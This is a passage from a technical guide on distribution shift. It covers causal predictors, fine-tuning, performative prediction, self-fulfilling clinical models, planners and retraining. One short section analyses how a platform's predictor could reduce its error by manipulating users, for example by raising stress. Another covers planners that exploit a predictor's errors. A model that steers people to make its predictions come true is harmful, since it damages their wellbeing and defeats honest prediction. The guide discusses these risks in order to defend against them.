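The strongest contrary evidence comes from Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They took 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and used published research to help sort the inputs by their causal relation to the outcome. For diabetes, they classed education and former smoking as causes, obesity as "arguably causal" because diabetes treatment can also increase weight, and high blood pressure as an effect. They then trained many kinds of models on each set of inputs.

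In all 16 tasks, models trained on all the inputs had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the old and new environments. Models trained on only the clear causes often did little better than predicting the most common outcome. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly more from the old environment to the new one than that of models trained on all the inputs. In all five tasks with known effects of the outcome, adding those effects to the causes improved accuracy in the new environment. IRM and four related methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal inputs.

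*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) accepts these results but disputes their interpretation. In three tasks with large gaps between the two kinds of model, many inputs classed as causal, such as birthplace and race for predicting income, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most. Many other inputs had a stable relation to it. Either some inputs were misclassified, or unrecorded variables affected the relations, so the tasks did not meet the conditions of the causal argument.

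In another simulation, the outcome depended on one stable input and several others. A model using every input predicted best when all the relations held, while a model using only the stable input predicted best when the other inputs' relations to the outcome reversed. If the inputs are independent, leaving out the others improves predictions only when their effects shrink to less than half their original size. The simulation tests stability rather than causality, because its formula makes the outcome depend on the supposedly non-causal inputs too.

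The theory and the experiments are compatible. Using only causes limits the damage from extreme shifts, but the shifts in these 16 tasks were apparently too mild to justify losing the information in the other inputs. In the readmission task, for example, Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of 46 inputs as clear causes. They note that if environments differ only in how common each combination of input values is, the best classifier is the same in all of them. As Liu and colleagues found, P(Y|X) often changes in tabular data too, but not always enough to change the best classification.

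Causal relations can also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt mention studies in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. The theorem of Richens and Everitt does not settle the dispute either, because it concerns agents that know what shift has occurred and adapt to it.

For most tabular problems, it therefore seems best to start with all the inputs and remove one only for a specific reason, such as a planned change in how staff record it. The case for using only inputs that cause the outcome is stronger when a large intervention is likely and an extreme error would do serious harm.

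### Broader data and pretraining

Broader training data can help because a model may fail completely on rare inputs and still have a low average error. Suppose 5% of the training patients are children, and a model is right for every adult and wrong for every child. Its error rate is 5%, but it would rise to 50% at a hospital where half of the patients are children. If half of the training patients had been children, a 5% error rate would mean the model was wrong for at most 10% of the children.

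*Generalizing to any diverse distribution* (Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. It shows that training on a uniform distribution over a fixed range of inputs gives the best worst-case guarantee across all deployment distributions that are spread widely enough over that range. The proof assumes that the correct answer for each input never changes, and that the model can reach the same average error whatever distribution it trains on. In practice, data are limited, so including more examples of rare cases may mean including fewer of common ones.

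Few developers can collect such broad data for their own task, so many start from a pretrained model. A model trained on photographs, drawings and sketches of dogs from many sources probably has features that work for all of them. Engineers then fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller dataset for their task. If that dataset contains only photographs, fine-tuning doesn't test the model on sketches. The model may come to rely on details that occur only in photographs and lose part of what it gained from pretraining.

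One remedy is gentle fine-tuning, which keeps the model close to its starting point. Loukas and colleagues bound the worst-case risk by the loss on the fine-tuning data plus twice the distance that fine-tuning moves the distribution of possible models. This bound is too weak to justify gentle fine-tuning, because it assumes a starting point that gives each answer with equal probability, so a model that stays close to it is close to guessing. With two classes, reducing the error from 50% to 5% requires a distance of at least 0.9. The bound is then at least 0.05 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.85, but an error rate can't exceed 1.

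The evidence for gentle fine-tuning comes from experiments. Loukas and colleagues cite one in which engineers fine-tuned language models on human preferences. Performance on familiar and unfamiliar data was correlated only while the models stayed close to their starting point.

### Recovering what fine-tuning loses

Another remedy is to average the model's parameters before and after fine-tuning:

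θ = (1 − α) θ_pretrained + α θ_fine-tuned

Averaging the parameters of the two models produces a single model that takes no more computation to run than either original. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues tried this in 2021 with CLIP, an image model pretrained on captioned pictures from the web. Accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet was 4 to 6 percentage points higher than with earlier methods, and accuracy on ImageNet itself also rose. Averaging works only if models with parameters between those of the two originals also perform well, which is more likely when one original was trained starting from the other. Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless model.

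An ensemble combines predictions instead of parameters, so it can include unrelated models. Kumar and colleagues combine a standard model with a robust one, for which engineers have used methods such as light fine-tuning or removing unstable features. They rescale each model's outputs until its average confidence on held-out training data equals its accuracy, then average the two sets of probabilities. Across their eleven natural shifts, the results were as follows:

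| Model | Accuracy on training distribution | Accuracy after shift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The ensemble works well if the standard model becomes less certain when the features it relies on are missing. Suppose the standard model gives the right answer a probability of 50%, and the robust model gives it 75%. The average is 62.5%, so the ensemble gives the same answer as the robust model. Calibration keeps an overconfident model from dominating the average. If the standard model gives the right answer a probability of 1% when 30% would be justified, and the robust model gives it 80%, the average is 40.5% and the ensemble is wrong. With calibrated probabilities, the average is 55% and the ensemble is right.

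The ensemble does not help when an unstable feature's correlation with the outcome reverses, because the standard model is then confidently wrong. Kumar and colleagues predicted that the ensemble's accuracy would then fall between that of the two models, and confirmed this on three artificial shifts. The robust model alone would be more accurate, but the developer would have to expect the reversal to know this.

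### Robustness or familiarity?

A pretrained model may recognize dogs in sketches because it has learned features that identify dogs across image styles, or because it has already seen many sketches of dogs. A standard test cannot distinguish these explanations if nobody knows what the pretraining data contained.

In 2023, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the pretraining images most similar to the test images and trained CLIP again. Its accuracy fell on some tests but remained high overall, so it had not simply memorized near-copies. In 2024, they trained CLIP on data that excluded whole styles, such as drawings and other renditions, and found that a significant part of its usual performance on a style came from having examples of that style in the training data. Much of the benefit of pretraining thus seems to come from including the same kinds of images as the test, rather than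 near-copies of particular test images.

This robustness is as good as any other for an operator whose deployment inputs are familiar to the model. It is less reassuring for inputs that are rare on the web, such as images from a new type of scanner. A developer can check how the model handles data it has not seen by testing it on private data or on data from after the pretraining period. Familiarity with more inputs also does not protect a model against a concept shift like the one at hospital B.

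### Choosing a strategy

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that every training method assumes something stays the same, and that the developer cannot test this assumption in advance. The choice of method therefore depends on what the developer knows about the coming change.

| What the developer knows | Suitable strategy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The groups will be the same, but their shares may change | Minimize the worst group's risk | Usually raises the average risk, and small groups give noisy results |
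| A particular input will become unreliable | Remove it, or vary it at random during training | Wastes information if the input stays reliable |
| Some relations will change, and data exist from many varied environments | Try IRM or a similar method, and compare it with ordinary training on whole environments left out | A relation can be stable in every training environment and still change later |
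| A large intervention will change the inputs but not how the causes produce the outcome | Use only the causes | Much less accurate if the change is mild |
| New kinds of inputs will appear, with the same correct answers | Collect broader data, or fine-tune a pretrained model gently and average it with the original | Does not help if the correct answers change |
| Nothing specific | Train the best ordinary model on all the inputs, and set aside money for deployment labels | Can fail badly if an important relation reverses |

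## Handling predictions that change the data

Most of the shifts in earlier examples came from outside the model, such as from a flu epidemic or a new record system. A model can also cause a shift itself, because people act on its predictions. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain that this pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

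The rule was accurate under the old policy, but basing a new policy on it would have been dangerous. A hospital that used the rule to send asthma patients home would have removed the care that kept their risk low. Testing on a random held-out set could not reveal this danger, because patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set.

The most accurate model was a neural network, with a ROC-AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients because, although it had learned the same pattern, they could correct it by changing one weight. The network had presumably learned the pattern too, perhaps along with others that nobody could see. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an interpretable model on one of the old datasets. It also predicted a lower risk for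 patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too had received earlier or more intensive care.

Caruana (2017) points out in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that whether the asthma pattern is a mistake depends on how the model is used. An insurer forecasting deaths under current care should assign asthma patients a lower risk, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not. Caruana also warns that deleting the asthma variable does not solve the problem, probably because other inputs, such as wheezing, carry some of the same information.

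Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) prove in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* that a change in treatment can cause a concept shift even if the patients and the effects of treatment stay the same. As in the earlier example of patients who live alone, the shift comes from a hidden variable, but here that variable is the treatment, and the model itself changes it. Suppose asthma patients have a 5% risk of death in intensive care and a 25% risk at home. Their overall risk is 6% if 95% of them go to intensive care, but it rises to 21% if a model's advice lowers that share to 20%.

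### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Each model f then produces its own deployment distribution, Q_f, so there is no single Q. The performative risk of f is its expected loss under Q_f.

Some predictions are self-fulfilling. If a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it expects a default, default becomes more likely. Others are self-defeating, as when a traffic app recommends a clear road and its users jam it. People can also change a model's inputs, for instance by rearranging their finances to get a better credit score.

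Social scientists discussed the problem of predictions changing outcomes, which also underlies the Lucas critique, long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that some forecasts can influence events and still come true.

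### When retraining converges

The usual response to a shift is to retrain on new data, but if the model caused the shift, the retrained model will cause another. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a repeated two-step process in which engineers fit the model and then deploying it changes the data.

Suppose a video platform predicts how many minutes people will watch a video and shows videos with high predictions more prominently, so that the average viewing time in minutes is 10 + 0.5 × the last prediction. If the first prediction is 0, people watch for 10 minutes, so the retrained model predicts 10. People then watch for 15 minutes, and the next predictions are 15, 17.5 and 18.75. The predictions approach 20, where they equal the average viewing time and retraining changes nothing. The model that predicts 20 is performatively stable, which means that it is the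 best model for the distribution it produces.

If the feedback factor is b instead of 0.5, the stable forecast is 10 / (1 − b), and each round of retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from this value by b. Retraining therefore converges only if b is between −1 and 1.

| Feedback factor b | Forecasts after each retraining, starting from 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Approaches 20 |
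| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Approaches 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | Grows without limit |
| −1.5 | 10, −5, 17.5, −16.25 | Swings ever more widely |

Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for models with many parameters. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

s × L / c < 1.

The sensitivity s is the most that the distribution can move, measured by optimal transport, for each unit of change in the model's parameters. L is an upper bound on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. The curvature c is large if the loss rises steeply on both sides of its minimum. For the squared loss of a single forecast, L and c are both 2, so the condition is s < 1, as in the video example.

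If predictions change the data too abruptly, there may be no stable model. Suppose every driver avoids a road when the forecast chance of a jam is 50% or more, and every driver takes it otherwise. A forecast of 0% causes a jam, so the retrained model predicts 100%. That forecast empties the road, so the next model predicts 0% again, and the forecasts keep alternating.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that two rounds of retraining can be enough to find the stable forecast. In the first row of the table, the forecast rises by 5 and then by 2.5, so b is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5 and the stable forecast is 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20. This shortcut requires b to stay constant and, in practice, enough data to measure the changes accurately.

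Hardt's remedy for strong feedback is to penalize large predictions. A penalty of strength δ divides each new forecast by 1 + δ, so retraining converges if b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With b = 1.5 and δ = 1, the forecasts approach 20 instead of growing without limit. But people then watch for 10 + 1.5 × 20 = 40 minutes, twice the forecast. The forecasts may still rank videos correctly, because each one is proportional to the part of the viewing time that does not depend on the model.

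The ranking can be wrong if feedback is stronger for some videos than for others. Suppose that, without feedback, people would watch one video for 10 minutes and another for 20. If b is 0.8 for the first video and 0.2 for the second, retraining without a penalty leads to forecasts of 50 and 25 minutes and ranks the less appealing video first.

### A stable model may not be the best one

The best model in this setting is the one with the lowest performative risk, and it need not be stable. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. For example, the chance of heads could be 70% + 0.2 × (forecast − 50%) for one group of tosses and 30% + 0.2 × (forecast − 50%) for the other.

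| Forecast for the first group | Actual chance of heads | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, ignoring feedback | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75%, the stable forecast | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83%, the best forecast | 77% | 0.183 |

The best forecast exaggerates because this makes the coin more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and best models are close together if the data change little in response to the model and the loss is strongly curved, but otherwise the gap can be large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case where retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. Perdomo proves that a model can be perfectly calibrated and stable and still have the worst possible performative risk. For example, if an event always happens with exactly the forecast probability, a 50% forecast is calibrated but no better than a coin toss, while a 100% forecast would always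 be right.

Low performative risk is not enough either, because a model can achieve it by influencing people. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) analyzes how an internet platform could reduce its prediction error by pushing users toward the behavior it predicted. In one example, a platform predicts which users of a stress-reduction app are at high risk of mental health problems, and could make its predictions more accurate by increasing those users' stress. Shmueli and Tafti offer no new evidence that platforms do this, but they show why a low error would not rule it out. A developer who cares about people's health should include it in the loss.

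Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a predictor so that the effects of its deployed predictions never serve as a reward. The predictor may forecast how people will react to its answers, but training is meant not to favor answers for the reactions they bring about. Honest predictions could still change outcomes. The proof that dangerous predictors would be rare depends on assumptions about training, and for part of the design the paper gives only requirements, not a finished algorithm.

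### When the model decides which outcomes are recorded

Decisions based on a model can also determine which outcomes anyone observes. Suppose a bank rejects any group of applicants with an estimated default rate above 15%. One small group has a true rate of 8%, but two of its first ten borrowers default. The bank estimates a rate of 20%, stops lending to the group, and never gets the data that would correct the estimate. If none of the first ten had defaulted, the bank would have kept lending and eventually learned the true rate. Retraining therefore tends to correct estimates that are too optimistic and preserve those that are too pessimistic.

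*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that using only accepted cases for retraining can undermine the usual guarantee that retraining converges to a stable model. It also shows how data from previously accepted cases can narrow the range of uncertainty, given an assumption about how P(Y|X) responds to the model. A simpler remedy for a bank is to accept a small random share of the applicants its model would reject, if it can afford the losses.

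The people in the data may also react to the predictions differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an app whose predictions affect both existing and potential users. In the worst case, existing users' outcomes move toward the predictions while the wider population's outcomes move away from them, so the model looks accurate on the only data available.

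### Accurate models that cause harm

A model can remain accurate after deployment and still make outcomes worse. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with advanced cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only those with good forecasts. The patients who benefit from radiotherapy are those with fast-growing tumors, but they have worse forecasts, so they no longer receive it. More of them die as a result, which matches the model's predictions.

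The opposite happens when staff use a model to prevent what it predicts. If doctors give a preventive drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have one, and the model appears to have overestimated their risk. The table gives invented figures for both cases, with half of the patients in each group.

| Change in policy | Affected group | Other group | All patients | ROC-AUC |
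|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy withdrawn from patients with fast-growing tumors (share surviving) | 40% → 20% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 45% | 0.65 → 0.75 |
| Preventive drug given to high-risk patients (share with a heart attack) | 40% → 15% | 10% → 10% | 25% → 12.5% | 0.70 → 0.56 |

A team that looked only at ROC-AUC would keep the model that costs lives and withdraw the one that halves the number of heart attacks. To interpret a change in ROC-AUC, the team needs to know whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyze, this information is enough:

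| Treated before | Treated now | If ROC-AUC rises | If ROC-AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with good forecasts | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with good forecasts | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients with bad forecasts | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients with bad forecasts | Harm | Benefit |

These conclusions assume a model with a single yes-or-no input and an unchanged mix of patients. Few hospitals meet these conditions, so the table is a reason not to read too much into ROC-AUC, but it doesn't replace measuring patients' outcomes.

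Calibration can mislead in a similar way. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment, then either no group's treatment changed or the change had no effect on the outcome. A model that stays perfectly calibrated after deployment therefore has not helped anyone by changing their treatment.

Retraining can reinforce a harmful policy. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital therefore withholds ECMO from such patients, they die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO machines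 improve, the hospital's data will not show that these patients could now survive.

### Estimating outcomes under a decision policy

To avoid these problems, the analyst can predict what would happen under a stated decision, for example the risk of death if a patient goes home. Balcarcel and colleagues call this "prediction under intervention". Ideally, the model gives the risk under each available decision, because the patients at highest risk are not always the ones who benefit most from treatment.

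Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 asthma patients with pneumonia. Doctors sent most of the severe cases to intensive care and most of the mild ones to an ordinary ward.

| Severity | In intensive care | Died | On an ordinary ward | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 60 (15%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 2 (2%) | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| All | 500 | 62 (12.4%) | 500 | 60 (12%) |

Intensive care reduces the risk of death for both severe and mild cases, although the totals show no difference. One way to correct the comparison is G-computation, which estimates the risk for each kind of patient under each treatment and then averages over all the patients. If everyone went to an ordinary ward, the death rate would be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%. If only severe cases went to intensive care, the rate would be 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 5% = 10%.

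Another method, inverse probability weighting, uses only the patients whose treatment matches the policy and weights each by 1 / the probability of that treatment. Only one in five severe cases went to an ordinary ward, so each of them counts five times, while each mild case on an ordinary ward counts 1.25 times. The estimate for sending everyone to an ordinary ward is (40 × 5 + 20 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 22.5%, as before.

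Both methods require three assumptions:

- Each recorded outcome is the one that the stated treatment produces, and one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome. This can fail if a policy fills the intensive care unit and the quality of care falls.
- The records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If this hospital had not recorded severity, the analyst would have only the misleading totals.
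- Every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment that the policy might assign. If every asthma patient had gone to intensive care, the data would contain nothing about the risk of those on an ordinary ward.

If these assumptions hold, a change in who gets treated does not make the predictions wrong. Mishler and Dalmasso therefore recommend such predictions to avoid constant retraining. The predictions can still become outdated if the treatment itself improves or the patients change in ways the records do not show.

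### When to run a randomized trial

A randomized trial is necessary if the stakes are high and the analyst can't defend these assumptions. It is also the most direct way to find out whether staff will follow the model's advice, since old records cannot show how they would respond. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier, but van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that other policies may have changed at the same time.

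One recommended way to evaluate a model that influences treatment is a cluster-randomized trial, which randomly assigns the model to some doctors, wards or hospitals and compares patients' outcomes rather than the accuracy of the predictions. Randomizing individual patients would be less reliable, because a doctor who sees the model's advice for some patients may start to treat the others differently.

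A cluster trial needs many patients, because those at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. With m patients per hospital and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the effective sample size is the actual number of patients divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 hospitals, 500 patients at each and a correlation of only 0.01, the 10,000 patients give about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. Balcarcel and colleagues add that trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

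Accurate predictions have not always led to better outcomes. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, in which an advising program that used student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. But an observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which students will drop out suggested that it had little or no effect on their success. In a trial of a tool that recommended programs for job seekers, caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations.

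### Planners that exploit prediction errors

A planner is a program that uses a learned predictor to compare possible actions and chooses the one with the best predicted result. Its choices determine which situations the predictor is used in next, and it tends to choose situations where the predicted results are better than the actual ones.

Suppose a planner can take a familiar action with a known value of 6, or one of 100 rarely tried actions that are each worth 5. The predictor's estimates for the rare actions are right on average but have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 10, so the planner will probably choose that action and get 5. A test on randomly chosen actions would show no bias, because the bias comes from choosing the highest estimate.

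Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, bounds the damage. Let η be the predictor's total excess logarithmic loss, in bits, on data from the policy that produced the training data. For each situation and action, the coverage ratio is how often the planner reaches it, divided by how often the training policy did. This ratio is a kind of importance weight. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in a plan's predicted value is at most

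δ + √(0.35 × c × η),

where c is any chosen limit on the coverage ratio and δ is the probability that the plan leads to a situation above that limit. With η = 0.001, c = 10 and δ = 0.02, the error is at most 0.08. If the plan is certain to lead somewhere that the training data never covered, δ is 1 and the bound is useless, however small η is. Suwandi proves that neither term can be left out.

A low training loss is therefore not enough to make a planner safe, because the planner's own choices determine δ. The operator can limit δ by allowing only plans that stay close to well-covered situations, or by collecting data on a promising but unfamiliar action before relying on it. The planner can also hand control to a human mentor in some situations. Suwandi shows how to set a cautious threshold so that prediction errors never cause the planner to skip a handover that an ideal predictor would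 have triggered. But this threshold does not guarantee that the planner will avoid a particular harmful event in every task. The results are purely theoretical. To use the bound, an operator would have to estimate η and the coverage ratios for a real system.

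## Updating, limiting or withdrawing a deployed model

After an alarm, the operator has to decide whether to leave the model running while someone looks for the cause. The operator should compare the model's current performance with how well staff would do without it, not with how well the model used to work. Hospital A's rule is wrong for 20.5% of patients at hospital B. If B's staff would misjudge 25% of patients on their own, the rule still helps, but if they would misjudge only 18%, the hospital should switch it off until it has something better.

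The longer-term response depends on what caused the shift. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, recommend recalibrating a medical model when a disease becomes more or less common, and retraining it when hospitals adopt a new treatment or a coding system that does not map onto the old one. After an unexpected event such as the emergence of a new disease, they consider temporarily switching the model off.

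| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | The model still ranks cases well, but its probabilities are too high or too low | Cannot separate cases that have the same score |
| Retrain | The relation between inputs and outcome has changed, and there are enough recent outcomes | Takes time, and the new version may make new mistakes |
| Adapt without labels | The inputs look different, but the correct answers are the same | Can reinforce the model's mistakes |
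| Abstain on some cases | The errors are concentrated in cases that the operator can recognize | Gives staff more work |
| Switch off | The model does worse than the alternative, or nobody can tell | Loses whatever benefit the model still had |

### Recalibrating

To recalibrate a model, an engineer collects recent outcomes and fits a curve that turns each old score into a corrected probability. The model stays the same. Dolin and colleagues suggest first finding the subgroup affected by the shift, then collecting labels for that subgroup.

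This would work well at hospital B, where the old predictions for the three admission groups are 10%, 25% and 60% and the true rates are 10%, 25% and 30%. The curve only has to lower 60% to 30%. Outcomes for about 84 frequently admitted patients would be enough to estimate the 30% rate with a standard error of five percentage points.

Recalibration is enough only because every patient with a score of 60% belongs to the group that nurses visit. If the model also gave 60% to patients who get no visits, a single corrected score would be wrong for both groups. The hospital would then have to add home visits as an input and retrain the model.

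### Choosing a retraining window

When engineers retrain a model, they have to decide how much old data to keep. More data reduces sampling error, but older data describes conditions that no longer hold.

A simple case is estimating a mean that rises by 0.2 per period, from 100 observations per period with a variance of 100. The engineer averages the last k periods to predict the next one. The sampling error is 100 / (100k) = 1/k. The data are on average (k + 1)/2 periods old, so the estimate is too low by 0.1(k + 1). The expected squared error of the estimated mean is therefore

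1/k + 0.01(k + 1)².

| Periods averaged | Sampling error | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.21 | 1.31 |

Three periods are best, and ten are worse than one. In general, with variance σ², n observations per period and a drift of d per period, the best window satisfies

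k²(k + 1) = 2σ² / (n d²).

The right-hand side is 50 here, so k is about 3.4. If the drift were a tenth as fast, the best window would be about 17 periods. With only ten observations per period, it would be about eight.

Real drift is rarely this steady. If the mean is constant except for a jump of 3 just before the latest period, a one-period window has an error of 1, while a three-period window has an error of 0.33 + 2² = 4.33. An operator who does not know the pattern can test several windows on past periods, using the sliding-window validation described earlier. If there is a known break, the operator should discard the data from before it.

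Another option is to keep all the data and let a model learn how the relation changes. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, trained a network on millions of artificial tables in which the causal relations shift over time. Given a new table with dates, the network extrapolates the change to later periods. Over 18 datasets, its accuracy on later data was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best other method tested. But eight of the datasets were artificial, and the method is meant for small tables. Extrapolation also cannot predict a sudden event with no precedent in the data.

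### Scheduled and triggered retraining

Retraining on a schedule, such as every quarter, is easy to plan and deals with drift too slow to set off an alarm. In the example above, the three-period average has an error of 0.49 in the first period after fitting. After five more periods without an update, the error rises to 0.33 + 1.4² = 2.29. But scheduled retraining responds late to sudden changes, and it can replace a good model unnecessarily or train the new one on faulty records.

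Triggered retraining waits for evidence of a change. It can respond sooner to a large shift, but it depends on a detector and usually on prompt outcomes. ADWIN, a detector that Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, also chooses the window. It keeps a list of recent values, such as 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one, and works as follows:

1. Add the newest value to the window.
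2. Split the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁, and compare their averages. Repeat this for many possible splits.
3. If the averages differ by more than a threshold for any split, drop the oldest values and check again.

In one version, the threshold is

√( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

n is the length of the window and δ sets the false-alarm rate. The window grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change, so it can supply the data for retraining.

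With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 older cases, an increase in the error rate from 17.5% to 40% would set off the detector after about 140 new cases. Detecting the three-point increase at hospital B would take roughly 16,000 cases before the change and another 16,000 after it. When the alarm comes quickly, the shortened window may contain too few cases to train a new model, so the operator may have to recalibrate or adjust the old one first.

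A known change in procedure is a good reason to check the model, but not always to retrain it. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) found no data shift when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which detects heart damage. It did find shifts when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests. Evaluating the model on a schedule, with extra checks after alarms and known changes, therefore seems better than replacing it on a schedule.

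### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a model during deployment using only the new inputs. Tent, a method that Dequan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, tries to reduce the entropy of the predictions:

H = −Σ p_y ln p_y

Here p_y is the probability the model gives to class y. Entropy is zero if one class has all the probability and highest if all classes are equally likely. With two classes, a 70/30 prediction has an entropy of 0.61 and a 90/10 prediction has 0.33. For each batch of inputs, Tent recomputes the averages and spreads that the network uses to standardize its internal features. It then adjusts the few parameters that rescale and shift those features to lower the average entropy. On ImageNet pictures with artificial noise, blur and similar faults, this reduced the error rate from about 60% to 44%.

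The method works when making the predictions more confident also makes them more accurate, but the entropy formula doesn't include the true outcome. In the two-feature example, a model can lower its entropy by making predictions that follow feature B with higher confidence, even though B is wrong 80% of the time in deployment. A model that assigns every input to the same class with probability 1 has the lowest possible entropy.

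Adapting a model over a long run can end in this kind of collapse. In 2023, Ori Press and colleagues tested adaptation methods on long streams of images with slowly changing faults. All but one of the leading methods, including some designed to prevent collapse, eventually did worse than a model that had never adapted. Resetting the model to its original state at regular intervals worked as well as or better than the leading methods.

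Recent methods limit the damage that adapting a model without labels can cause. COME (2025) allows a model's predictions to remain uncertain instead of pushing them all toward certainty. ReservoirTTA (2025) keeps several adapted versions of a model, each for one type of condition, so that adapting to fog does not undo an earlier adaptation to snow. Mona Schirmer and colleagues (2025) extended sequential risk monitoring to models that adapt without labels, which warns the operator when adaptation fails. None of these methods removes the basic problem that unlabelled inputs cannot reveal a concept shift.

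Most of this evidence comes from images. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) reports less encouraging results from intensive care, using a different method for learning from unlabelled data. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, of whom about 11 developed sepsis, a model trained on data from 2008 to 2010 would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than in its original period. Adding 1,500 unlabelled recent patients to labelled training data up to 2016 left the number of missed cases about the same.

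An operator who uses test-time adaptation should keep a frozen copy of the original model, score both versions on a random sample of labelled cases, and go back to the original if the adapted version does worse.

### Using a few labels or early outcomes

When the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, correcting the model requires labelled data, but a few cases can be enough. In the example given earlier, Zeng and colleagues adjusted a network using 32 labelled cases from each new state.

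Choosing the settings took another 32 labelled cases, so the true number of labels was higher. These cases had to include equal numbers of each outcome, and if one case in ten is positive, finding 16 positive cases takes about 160 labels. On two of the three prediction tasks, dividing 64 labelled cases equally between choosing settings and adjusting the network worked clearly better than using all of them to choose settings. On the third, predicting income, it made little difference. The technique for adjusting the network mattered less than expected, since updating all its parameters and updating a small added set gave similar results.

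Sometimes there are no recent outcomes at all because the outcome takes years. An earlier outcome can then help. Say that an agency wants to predict which newly arrived asylum seekers will have a job after two years. It has two-year outcomes for an older group and one-year outcomes for a more recent one. The following figures are invented:

- In the older group, 30% had a job after one year. Of these, 70% had a job after two years, compared with 10% of the rest.
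- In the recent group, 50% had a job after one year.

The older group alone gives an estimated two-year rate of 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 10% = 28%. Substituting the one-year rate gives 50%. Combining the two sources gives 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%, which accounts for both the better job market and the difference between one-year and two-year employment.

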